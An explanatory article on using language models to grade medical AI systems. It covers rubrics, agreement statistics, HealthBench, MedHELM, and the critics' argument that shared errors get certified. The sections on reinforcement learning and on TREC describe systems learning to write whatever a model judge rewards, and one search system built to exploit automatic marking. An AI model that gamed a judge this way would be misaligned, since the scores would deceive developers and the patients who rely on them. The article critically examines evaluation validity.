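# Closed Evaluation Loops in Medical AI: Models Grading Models Without External Ground Truth

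## How a medical AI system comes to be graded by another model

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Hospitals, companies and the public now use them to answer health questions, draft clinical notes, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. At first, researchers asked clinicians to assess the quality of the answers. Since about 2024 they have increasingly used a second language model instead, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The second model is the model judge, and the system it grades is the system under test.

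Besides marking answers, models write the test cases, play the patients and draft the marking criteria. Developers use the resulting scores to train the next version of the system. Scores from such a pipeline could keep rising even if clinicians saw no improvement in the answers and patients were no better off. People disagree about how often this happens and how anyone would notice.

### One question from start to finish

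Suppose a developer wants to test how a chatbot responds to a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A good answer includes a warning that ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure and that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys. It also includes a question about whether she has kidney disease or takes water tablets, and an alternative such as paracetamol.

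A test case may be a question that a real patient sent to a clinic, or one of several thousand similar questions that the developer asked a language model to invent. When a model invents the question, its output takes the place of a real person with the problem.

If the chatbot asks about her kidneys, the test needs a patient who can reply. A volunteer or an actor could do this, but an automated test uses a simulated patient, which is a language model instructed to play the woman, often with a short file of facts about her medical history.

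Evaluators next need a standard for a good answer. If a question has one right answer, they can use a reference answer. This question doesn't, so they use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. For example, a response might gain five points for the warning about kidneys and lose eight for telling her that the combination is safe for everyone. Either doctors or a model can write the rubric.

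A grader, either a clinician or a model judge, then reads the conversation, uses the rubric to assess which criteria the answer meets, and adds up the points.

Many evaluations end once the judge's score is reported, but a developer can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The chatbot therefore learns to write whatever the judge tends to reward. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, notes that developers often rely on model judges for this kind of training when no single reference answer exists.

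### What makes the loop closed

A closed loop is an evaluation in which no stage uses evidence from outside the models involved. Such evidence is called an external anchor, and it is something the models did not produce and cannot work out from the text. Examples include a real patient record behind the case, a clinician's input to the rubric, a doctor's marks to compare with the judge model's, a test result, and patient follow-up. A partly closed loop has an anchor at some stages, while a fully closed loop has none. Using a different company's model at each stage does not add an anchor, though it may reduce the number of mistakes the models share.

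Real pipelines tend to combine human and model work. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes every stage of one. Some cases came from de-identified patient records, some came from textbooks and guidelines, and some were invented. Language models then generated more cases from these. A model played the patient, using a script that combined a medical record with a personality. Medical experts set the dimensions of the rubrics, and models drafted candidate criteria. The company's own clinicians chose the criteria that suited each case and weighted each one from −10 to 10. Models expanded that set, and the team trained a further model on it to write new rubrics while the medical model was being trained. Another model graded the medical model's answers, and those grades became the reward.

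Clinicians and real records shaped the start of this pipeline, and models ran the rest. The team checked its rubric writer against experts on 100 cases and reported 92.7% consistency. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the consistency, and two criteria matched if they belonged to the same dimension, whatever their wording, which is a fairly lenient test. The team calls its arrangement a "closed-loop system", a favorable engineering term meaning that feedback flows back into training.

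Other developers put the outside check in a different place. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three language models each propose criteria for a medical question, a fourth keeps only those that all three support, and the system is trained on scores from the resulting rubric. Two human experts compared these rubrics with rubrics from a single model, without knowing which were which, and rated them more clinically relevant. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that learned entirely from simulated encounters. Its developers then tested it on clinician-validated scenarios, and clinicians who played the patients in live conversations rated its empathy. Both loops are partly closed, but the psychiatric one has a stronger outside check because people judged the finished system's behaviour rather than only the scoring criteria.

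### Judging formats and the price of a clinician's time

A judge can work in three formats. It can score one answer at a time, on a scale or against a rubric. This is by far the most common: Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found it in 42 of 49 healthcare studies. (A scoping review maps what research exists on a subject without pooling the results.)

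A judge model can also compare two answers and name the better one, as judges did in seven of the 49 studies. People and models often find it easier to rank two answers than to score each one. However, comparing every pair takes more judgments, since ten answers need ten scores but 45 comparisons. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders. *ConRub-Med* uses a comparison only if both orders give the same winner. Comparisons also can't show when both answers are dangerous, because they only rank one above the other.

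The simplest format is pass or fail. The judge labels a whole answer safe or unsafe, or marks whether it meets a single criterion, and many rubric scores are sums of these marks. The Baichuan team found that when a criterion described something undesirable, the judge often reported whether the answer was good or bad, rather than whether it met the criterion as instructed. The team had to write separate instructions for desirable and undesirable criteria.

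A model is useful as a grader because free text, unlike multiple-choice answers, cannot simply be checked against a key. Older automatic measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they would score "you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril" as nearly identical to "you cannot take ibuprofen with lisinopril". Catching the difference requires understanding the sentence. Clinicians can do this, but *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes their review as expensive and variable.

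*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on how long grading takes. In one study of record summaries, a model judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. In another, clinicians spent 1,618 hours on a single dataset, labelling 13,290 statements from hospital narratives as supported or unsupported by the patient's record. They spent roughly seven minutes on each statement. A developer who wants to test a new version every week cannot get that much clinician time, and one who wants a reward for every training answer needs far more.

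### Reading the agreement figures

Before relying on a judge, researchers usually run a judge validation. They compare its marks on a sample with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth, which mostly means clinicians' ratings. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), if agreement passes a chosen threshold, researchers commonly accept the model as a replacement and then use only its ratings. Whether they accept it therefore depends heavily on which agreement figure they choose.

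Take an invented example in which a clinician and a model judge each label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Clinician: safe | Clinician: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 84 | 6 |
| Judge: unsafe | 6 | 4 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two labels match, here 84 + 4, or 88%. This is lower than the 90% a judge would reach by labeling every answer safe without reading it.

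Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The clinician and the judge each call 90% of answers safe, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The clinician and the judge agree on 88% of answers, so their kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a judge that labels every answer safe gets 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second scoping review by a different team, cites a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59.

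Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge caught. Here it caught four of ten, or 40%, which can't be inferred from the 88%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that the judge let through, here 84 of 90. A judge can gain one by giving up some of the other. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model judge flagged all six answers that most of the clinicians considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 100%. With only six such answers, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity reaches down to 61%. The judge's specificity was 55%, so it also flagged nearly half of the safe answers.

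Macro F1 combines both kinds of mistake in one number. For each label, the F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it used the label with the share of true cases it found. In the example, both figures are 4 out of 10 for "unsafe", which gives an F1 of 0.40, and 84 out of 90 for "safe", which gives 0.93. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.67. Each label counts equally, so a low F1 on the rare label lowers the result as much as an equally low F1 on the common one.

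For scores on a scale, the intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Suppose a clinician scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary correlation is 1, because the order and spacing match. The intraclass correlation is about 0.77 in the version that counts the judge's constant one-point shift as disagreement; another version ignores the shift. The judge that took 22 seconds per summary reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians.

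### A ladder of anchors

All these figures depend on what is in the clinician's column of the table, which does not have to be a clinician's reading of a text. The possible reference standards can be roughly ranked.

The lowest rung is a clinician reading the chatbot's answer. This outside opinion is better if it is blinded, meaning that the clinician doesn't know which system wrote the answer. But this clinician sees only the text. One who has seen the patient knows more, and in the ibuprofen case might have noticed swollen ankles that the woman never mentioned. The next rung is a laboratory test. A blood test of kidney function can show whether ibuprofen was a bad idea for her, regardless of what anyone thought of the answer. The top rung is the patient outcome, such as whether her knee improved or whether she ended up in hospital. Ratings of what someone wrote or decided are process measures,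 and they can look excellent while the outcome stays the same.

Stronger kinds of evidence take more money and time to collect, and they are not better for every purpose. A laboratory test settles only one narrow point. Most people who take ibuprofen for a few days suffer no serious harm whether the advice they get is good or bad, so an outcome study would need a great many patients to detect a difference between two chatbots.

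Still, the choice of rung can change the result. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria who drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. In a blinded review of the notes, academic physicians rated the assisted plans more favourably. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were mixed. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. The study did not include a model judge, but it matters for model judges because most are validated on the lowest rung, against physicians who only read the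 text, and that rung gave the most favourable results in Nigeria.

### How common the practice is

In the review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues report that 13 used no human experts to validate the judge. The true number may be lower, because the review's supplementary table lists the number of experts as "not specified" for more than half of the 13. Among the studies that did use experts, the median number was three. Thirty-six of the 49 reported no test for bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from the judge's own model family. Twenty-seven used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. One of the studies with no experts used agreement among AI models as its measure of agreement.

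The other review found 134 studies, nearly three times as many. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134.

The two teams searched different sets of databases with different terms. The 49-study team searched six databases for broad terms such as "language model" and "evaluation", which returned 11,727 records. A keyword filter removed 11,006 of them before anyone screened titles. The team did not search arXiv, the server where most AI research first appears, so it found preprints mainly when another paper cited them. The 134-study team searched arXiv and four other databases for exact phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge". Its search also ran a month longer, to the end of February 2026. That explains some of the gap but not most of it, since the larger review has 81 studies from 2025 alone and the smaller one has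 only 36 from 2025 and 2026 together. Some studies appear in both reviews, so adding the totals would count them twice. Neither review covers what companies do privately, and the 49-study team believes that practical use substantially exceeds what is recorded in the literature.

Some researchers think that if a model judge agrees with clinicians on a representative sample about as closely as clinicians agree with each other, it can grade the remaining cases in their place. Critics answer that the judge and the system under test have learned from much of the same text, so the judge will approve the errors they share. Others think that only patient outcomes can show whether a medical AI system is any good, and that neither a model's grades nor a clinician's reading of a transcript is enough.

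## The case that a tested model judge can stand in for clinicians

The case for model judges rests on a comparison with the clinicians who would otherwise do the grading, who are scarce and disagree with each other. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Their ratings cost $9.17 per response, and the average kappa between two clinicians was only 0.32.

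Supporters treat this disagreement as the standard that a judge has to meet. If two competent doctors mark the same answer differently, an evaluation that relies on one of them already contains some error. They argue that if a judge differs from one doctor no more than a second doctor would, it adds no more error than the second doctor. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, follows this reasoning. It compared the marks of two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, and used the agreement between the groups as the reference point for its automated judge.

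Supporters also argue that checking an answer is easier than writing one. A chatbot advising the woman who takes lisinopril has to know that ibuprofen could harm her kidneys, but a judge only has to check whether the answer contains that warning, because a doctor has already put the medical knowledge into the criterion. Explicit guidance seems to help. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge that scored medical answers from 0 to 3. Its average error was 1.20 points with a basic prompt, 0.94 after its developers added examples marked by experts, and 0.62 after they added scoring guidelines. It also caught some mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as a drug wrongly listed as an asthma treatment.

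Finally, model judges make much larger tests affordable. The most expensive judge in the Rwandan study cost about $0.12 per response. At that price, $10,000 would buy more than 80,000 automated evaluations, compared with roughly 1,100 human ones. Suppose that scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100. If a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on 50 cases each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 25 × √(2/50), or 5 points, which is too large to reliably detect a two-point improvement. With 5,000 cases each, the standard error falls to half a point, and the improvement is easy to detect.

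Adding cases averages out only random errors. If a judge scores both versions too low by the same amount, the error cancels out in the comparison, but a bias toward one version's writing style remains however many cases the developer adds.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to put this argument into practice. It contains 5,000 health conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people deliberately probing models for weaknesses, so they are not transcripts of real consultations. The human input is mainly in the rubrics. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries,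 according to *Introducing HealthBench*, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), *Does the Citation Matter?*, an answer gains seven points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses eight if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

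The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion. It writes a short explanation and marks the criterion as met or not met. The answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but it need not include every example listed after a phrase such as "for example". The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible points. Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and one criterion worth −8 for a dangerous mistake. An answer that meets the first two scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. If it also makes the mistake, it scores 4 out of 15, or 27%. A model's overall score is its average across conversations, with anything below zero counted as zero.

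To test the grader, OpenAI asked physicians to do the same job. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting data. Each physician saw a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. Of the 262 physicians, 186 made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 such combinations, with usually two physicians judging each. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against their marks. OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that the grader's rate of agreement with physicians fell in the same range.

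The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44, and one that guessed at random in the right proportions would have 0.50. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which is much better than either but still far from 1, and the claim is that physicians' scores are equally far from 1.

This validation covered only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, not the tens of thousands written for particular cases, such as the one about warfarin. The case-specific criteria may well be easier to mark because they are more concrete, but the parity result does not establish this.

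OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's 525 cases, each with its own rubric developed by physicians, and a scoring procedure that adjusts for the length of the answer. Length matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a medical version of an open model, and its score on the original HealthBench rose by 9.9 points, or 4.6 points after they adjusted for length.

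### Repeating the test with other graders

Two teams have since compared model graders with physicians on HealthBench material. Agnoli and colleagues wanted to grade more than 3,400 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, against 41,180 criteria. They had no clinicians to do the grading, so they first checked GPT-4.1 on a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and tested nine grader configurations, including recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also ran a check in English on 52 cases.

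| Test | Grader | Macro F1, grader and physicians | Macro F1, between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Hisada and colleagues, English | Several models | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Hisada and colleagues, Japanese | Nine configurations | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |

The result from Agnoli and colleagues supports OpenAI's claim, while the English check goes against it, though on a small sample. The two columns of Japanese figures measure different things, so the graders' clear lead there doesn't show that they outperformed the physicians. Two physicians marked each case, and a group that included physicians then resolved their disagreements to produce a reference standard. The team compared the graders with this standard and the physicians with each other. Against the standard, the two sets of physician marks scored 0.858 and 0.898, both slightly above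 the best grader. This comparison favors the physicians, because their own marks helped create the standard. On balance, the best graders seem to have come close to an individual physician.

The Japanese study also somewhat supports the idea that checking is easier than answering. Its best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, runs on a single graphics processor and did better with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It matched Claude Opus 5.5, a far more expensive model.

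Even a good grader cannot make up for a bad rubric, however. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench criteria. In one case, a breastfeeding woman asked about the timing of her antidepressant. One criterion deducted ten points for advising her to skip or split doses without consulting her psychiatrist, while another awarded seven points for suggesting split or skipped doses if she felt tired. The same advice could meet both criteria, so a grader that applied each one perfectly would both penalize and reward it.

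### MedHELM's jury

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used three judges instead of one. It is a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, 13 of which call for free-text answers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each scored those answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score was the average of the nine ratings. The team chose models from different companies because they hoped to reduce the effect of any one model's biases.

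Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers (31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions) on the same three scales. At least two clinicians rated each answer. The jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury was a valid "stand-in for clinician raters".

That conclusion goes further than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so its true agreement could be much lower or much higher than the clinicians' 0.43. The jury's agreement was higher than the clinicians' on patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but lower on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, an older automatic measure of how similar two texts are, also scored slightly above the clinicians overall, at 0.44, so exceeding their figure isn't enough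 to show that a judge can replace them.

The calculation favoured the jury in two ways. The team compared the jury's average with the clinicians' average, which is steadier than any one clinician's rating, but compared clinicians with each other in pairs. It also rescaled each rater's scores first, so being consistently too generous would not have lowered the jury's measured agreement with clinicians. The other 11 free-text benchmarks had no clinician ratings, which Bedi and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

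### Judges for narrower tasks

Agreement tends to be higher when the task is narrow. Croxford and colleagues (2025) built a judge around the PDSQI-9, a nine-item instrument that physicians use to rate summaries of patient records. The judge's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.818. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that, in the same study, neither adding the judge to the group of physician raters nor substituting it for one of them significantly changed the instrument's reliability.

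This is close to a direct test of the claim that a judge adds no more error than another clinician. But it covers a judge working alongside physicians, so it doesn't show what would happen if the judge were the only rater. Record summaries are also a favourable case, because the facts needed to check a summary are in the record.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* uses questions that real patients asked an AI system around the time of surgery. Physicians and the judge sorted the system's answers into the same four categories and agreed on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.85.

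Even within one narrow field, how closely a model judge agrees with a clinician can depend on the criterion. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, a trainee and a model judge rated a sample of 640 answers to questions about eye problems. On accuracy, the judge agreed with the ophthalmologist (kappa 0.79) more closely than the trainee did (0.66). On completeness, the trainee agreed more closely (0.57, compared with 0.44 for the judge). Because the comparison included only two doctors, its results also depend heavily on who they were.

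### A calibrated jury

The fullest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 real cases from public hospitals in South Africa. For each case, a panel of two specialists read the full file, including laboratory results and scans, and agreed on a diagnosis. The panel then scored an AI model's diagnosis and, for 30 cases, the ward doctors' diagnosis as well. It gave marks from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses, the reasoning and patient safety.

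The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. It received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer and scored the other diagnoses against them. It did not see the full file.

The jury ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panels but scored them more harshly, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on average. The team corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the jury's scores to the panel's. The curve never falls, so it removes the harshness without reversing the order of any two scores. To check the correction, the team repeatedly fitted it on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. For the main diagnosis, the typical error fell from 1.4 points to 1.0, which is still substantial on a five-point scale.

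A second set of panels rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses, seeing only what the jury had seen. After calibration, the jury matched or outperformed these panels on every measure of error and agreement. Rouillard and colleagues also found that the jury gave high safety scores to 4.2% of the diagnoses that the first panel considered dangerous. The second panels' rate was 16.7%, but this figure is very uncertain because it reflects at most two mistakes. The jury was no safer than its individual members because the three judges tended to miss the same dangerous diagnoses.

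The South African study found no sign that judges favoured their own answers or those of other models from the same company. The average difference was at most 0.041 points, which is statistically compatible with zero. In the Rwandan results, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1.66 times the odds of giving a higher rating to answers from its own family, and GPT-5 had 1.23 times the odds. The clinicians' preference for human-written answers was stronger, at 2.65 times the odds. The South African judges may have shown less favouritism because they were given a correct diagnosis.

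That diagnosis is also the main limit on what the study can show. Two specialists had already diagnosed each patient, which provided an external anchor and was the most expensive part of the process. The jury took over comparing other diagnoses with theirs. This still saved a lot, because the team could reuse the panels' work to score another 3,034 diagnoses. Without the specialists' answer, the jury had the narrower task of helping to pick out ward diagnoses that were likely to be wrong.

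### Ranking versions and replacing the panel

Supporters make two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that a model judge can rank versions of a system or pick out cases for a clinician to review. The stronger claim is that its scores can replace those of a panel of clinicians.

A judge that is too harsh or too lenient can still rank systems well if it treats them all alike. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) recommends its judge as a proxy for "large-scale comparative experiments". Physicians and the judge scored 150 AI-written intake notes from each of two datasets, and on one dataset their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the scale. Rouillard and colleagues also have good evidence that a model jury can rank systems. Their jury and the panels put eight sources of diagnoses in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 after calibration (1 means identical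 rankings).

Judging is harder when two models are close in quality. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used judges to compare two medical models on questions written by clinicians. One judge preferred the first model 58.8% of the time and another 52.8%, which was too close to call. They had validated their judges only on pairs of answers where all the clinicians agreed, so the results do not show how well the judges handle pairs on which clinicians disagree.

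Picking out cases for review is an even less demanding task for a model judge. Rouillard and colleagues had the jury compare the ward's diagnoses with those of several AI models. The lower the jury rated the safety of the AI diagnoses relative to the ward's, the more likely the specialist panel was to disagree with the ward. A false alarm from such a system takes up some of a specialist's time, and a missed case leaves the patient no worse off than without the system, provided that the hospital keeps its usual checks.

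Replacing the panel is much more demanding, because the judge's scores have to be right in absolute terms, on every criterion that matters, and for rare dangerous answers as well as common harmless ones. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that hospitals may consult these scores when they choose a model, so a judge needs to agree with experts under the conditions in which people will use it. Existing studies support the modest claim fairly well, but they support replacement only for particular judges on particular tasks, and usually with few clinicians.

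### What would refute the claim

Some teams set a pass mark for their judges, so the claim of parity with clinicians can be tested and can fail. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked answers to 159 items without seeing the judge's marks or each other's. The judge would pass if its macro F1 was no lower than the bottom quarter of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second criterion is lenient because a smaller study has a wider interval, which makes passing easier.

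Williams and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion only if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. If the data were too uncertain, they called the result inconclusive. The best of five judges, Claude Opus 4.1, passed on four of 11 criteria, and the best jury passed on five. On demographic bias, almost every judge gave every answer a perfect score, while the local clinicians saw problems in some of them. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician and 0.32 between clinicians.

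These judges failed by the standard that supporters propose. Supporters can reply that the rubric used broad ratings instead of the concrete criteria in HealthBench, and that the prompts were simple and contained no Rwandan guidelines. Williams and colleagues accept that better prompts might narrow the gap. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim, because a judge validated with one rubric in one setting would need to be tested again in the next.

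Rouillard and colleagues checked whether their jury ranked systems differently from specialists, missed dangerous diagnoses more often than a second panel, or favoured its own company's models. If a large study clearly found any of these problems, supporters would find it hard to explain away. However, all of these tests treat clinicians' marks as the truth, so a judge could pass every one while sharing the clinicians' mistakes.

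## The case that models grading models certify their own errors

Critics argue that a model judge will approve any mistake it shares with the system under test. The argument developed in information retrieval, the field that builds and tests search engines. A search engine and a judge of its results do almost the same job, since both predict which documents a person will find useful.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run TREC, a yearly set of tests for search systems, since 1991. Teams run the same searches over the same documents and submit ranked lists. Human assessors read the documents that the teams ranked highest and mark which ones are relevant, and those marks become the answer key. A typical test takes six contractors two to four weeks, so having a language model do the marking was appealing. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*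 (2023) warned early on that evaluating search systems this way could be circular.

### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argued that when a model writes the answer key, no system can score higher than that model, because reproducing the key exactly earns full marks. If a better search engine finds a useful document that the model had marked irrelevant, the engine loses marks. A new model can therefore score worse than the old model that wrote the key because it avoids the old model's mistakes.

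Soboroff encountered a version of this problem in 2001, when he and two colleagues replaced human judgments with a random selection, treating documents picked at random from the teams' submissions as the correct answers. This made the best systems look like the worst. A later analysis explained that the method rewarded systems for finding the same documents as other systems, so it undervalued the best systems, which stood out by finding documents the others missed.

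Human answer keys also limit the performance an evaluation can measure, as Soboroff accepts. But people use search engines, so matching human judgment is a sensible goal. A model's answer key may set that limit below the actual performance of the systems under test, especially if they contain the same model. In medicine, a model writing the rubric for the woman who takes lisinopril might leave out the question about water tablets, and a chatbot that asked it would get no credit.

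He allows one exception. A model can still usefully measure the competing systems if it has information they lack, such as human marks on the same searches.

### When the judge becomes part of the system

At TREC 2024, Umbrela, a grading tool that uses a language model, ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order as human assessors did. The researchers who compared the two rankings concluded that Umbrela could replace the humans. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) disagreed. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89 across all 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20, where researchers most need to tell systems apart.

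Clarke's team had also entered a system built to exploit automatic marking. It gathered documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them largely by those grades. The system ranked fifth by Umbrela's marks but 28th by the human assessors' marks.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used Umbrela's marks to reorder its results before submitting them. The reordering improved the systems according to the human marks. But among the top 60 systems, tau between the Umbrela and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40, so Umbrela tended to rank those five in the reverse of the human order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's marks but 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones.

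This is an extreme case, because the simulated systems had the marks later used to grade them. The human assessors had also covered only 27 searches. A real developer would have to imitate the judge, but the entry that came fifth and 28th suggests imitation can be enough.

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a 2026 workshop paper by Dietz, describes how a whole field could reach this point without anyone cheating. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems and find that it agrees well with people. Developers then find that a similar judge improves their own products, for example by choosing the best of several drafts or filtering training data. The improvement is real, so the practice spreads. The judge now grades systems that contain something like itself, and its scores partly measure how closely a system follows the judge. People go on citing the original validation, although it doesn't cover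 these systems.

Dietz gives four conditions for trusting a model judge:

1. The judge is independent of the system under test, so they do not share a model family, prompts or training signals.
2. The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, such as whether an answer meets one criterion, instead of giving an overall grade.
3. People supply material for the evaluation that a language model cannot guess from the question alone.
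4. People check the judge again in every round, with new systems and new human marks.

HealthBench's narrow criteria are easy to inspect, but it is harder to tell whether a model could guess them. Most models could predict that a doctor's rubric for the lisinopril question will mention the kidneys, but none could predict the woman's blood test result. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest checking this by having a model write its own version of the human material, using that version in the evaluation, and seeing whether the ranking of systems changes. Replacing the specialists' diagnoses in the South African study would probably change the ranking, because the specialists drew on scans and laboratory results.

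Dietz expects independence to be the condition that fails, and medical developers who train on a judge's scores have already lost some of it. Using several judges or hiding the prompts may not restore it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of her argument, points out that developers can build any such safeguard into their systems too, and says that only human judgment remains outside those systems. That is true only of new human judgments, because developers can train on old ones.

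### Shared errors in medical grading

In medicine the worry is more that both models learned from much of the same text than that developers copy the judge. Li and colleagues call this the "shared ignorance problem". If neither model has learned that a treatment is dangerous in a rare disease, the system under test will recommend it and the judge will approve. They expect such gaps to be worst for rare diseases, under-represented populations and care outside Western countries, because medical training data comes disproportionately from English-language academic hospitals. The Rwandan judges' failure to detect demographic bias fits this pattern.

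An invented example shows how agreement figures can hide the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 100 contain a harmful error. The judge model shares 40 of these errors and misses them all. It catches 90% of the other 60 and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 correct answers. The developers use the judge's reports to fix the chatbot and cut the errors the judge can detect from 60 to 5. They don't fix the 40 shared errors because the judge never reported them.

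| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a harmful error | 100 | 45 |
| Harmful errors the judge catches | 54 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers the judge flags | 18 | 19.1 |
| True error rate | 10% | 4.5% |
| Error rate the judge reports | 7.2% | about 2.4% |
| Agreement with the truth | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Sensitivity | 54% | 10% |

The chatbot has improved, partly because of the judge. But the error rate the judge reports has gone from about three-quarters of the true rate to about half, and the judge now misses nine in ten of the remaining harmful errors. Percent agreement rose because more of the answers are correct, and correct answers are easy to agree on.

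The developers could have seen the problem in kappa, which falls from 0.59 to 0.10, or in sensitivity, but calculating either correctly requires a reference standard that labels the 40 shared errors as errors. Suppose they had instead validated the judge, before the fixes, against a second model with the same gap in knowledge. That model would label only the 60 visible errors as errors. The judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 90% and an agreement of 97.6%, both higher than its true figures. Li and colleagues describe this problem when they write that agreement cannot separate accurate grading from shared ignorance.

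Shared errors can also make a judge rank models wrongly, even though ranking is the best-supported use of model judges. Imagine a rival version that removes all 40 shared errors but still has 40 visible ones. Its true error rate is 4.0%, slightly better than the first version's 4.5%. The judge would report about 5.5% for the rival and 2.4% for the first version, so the developers would release the more dangerous chatbot.

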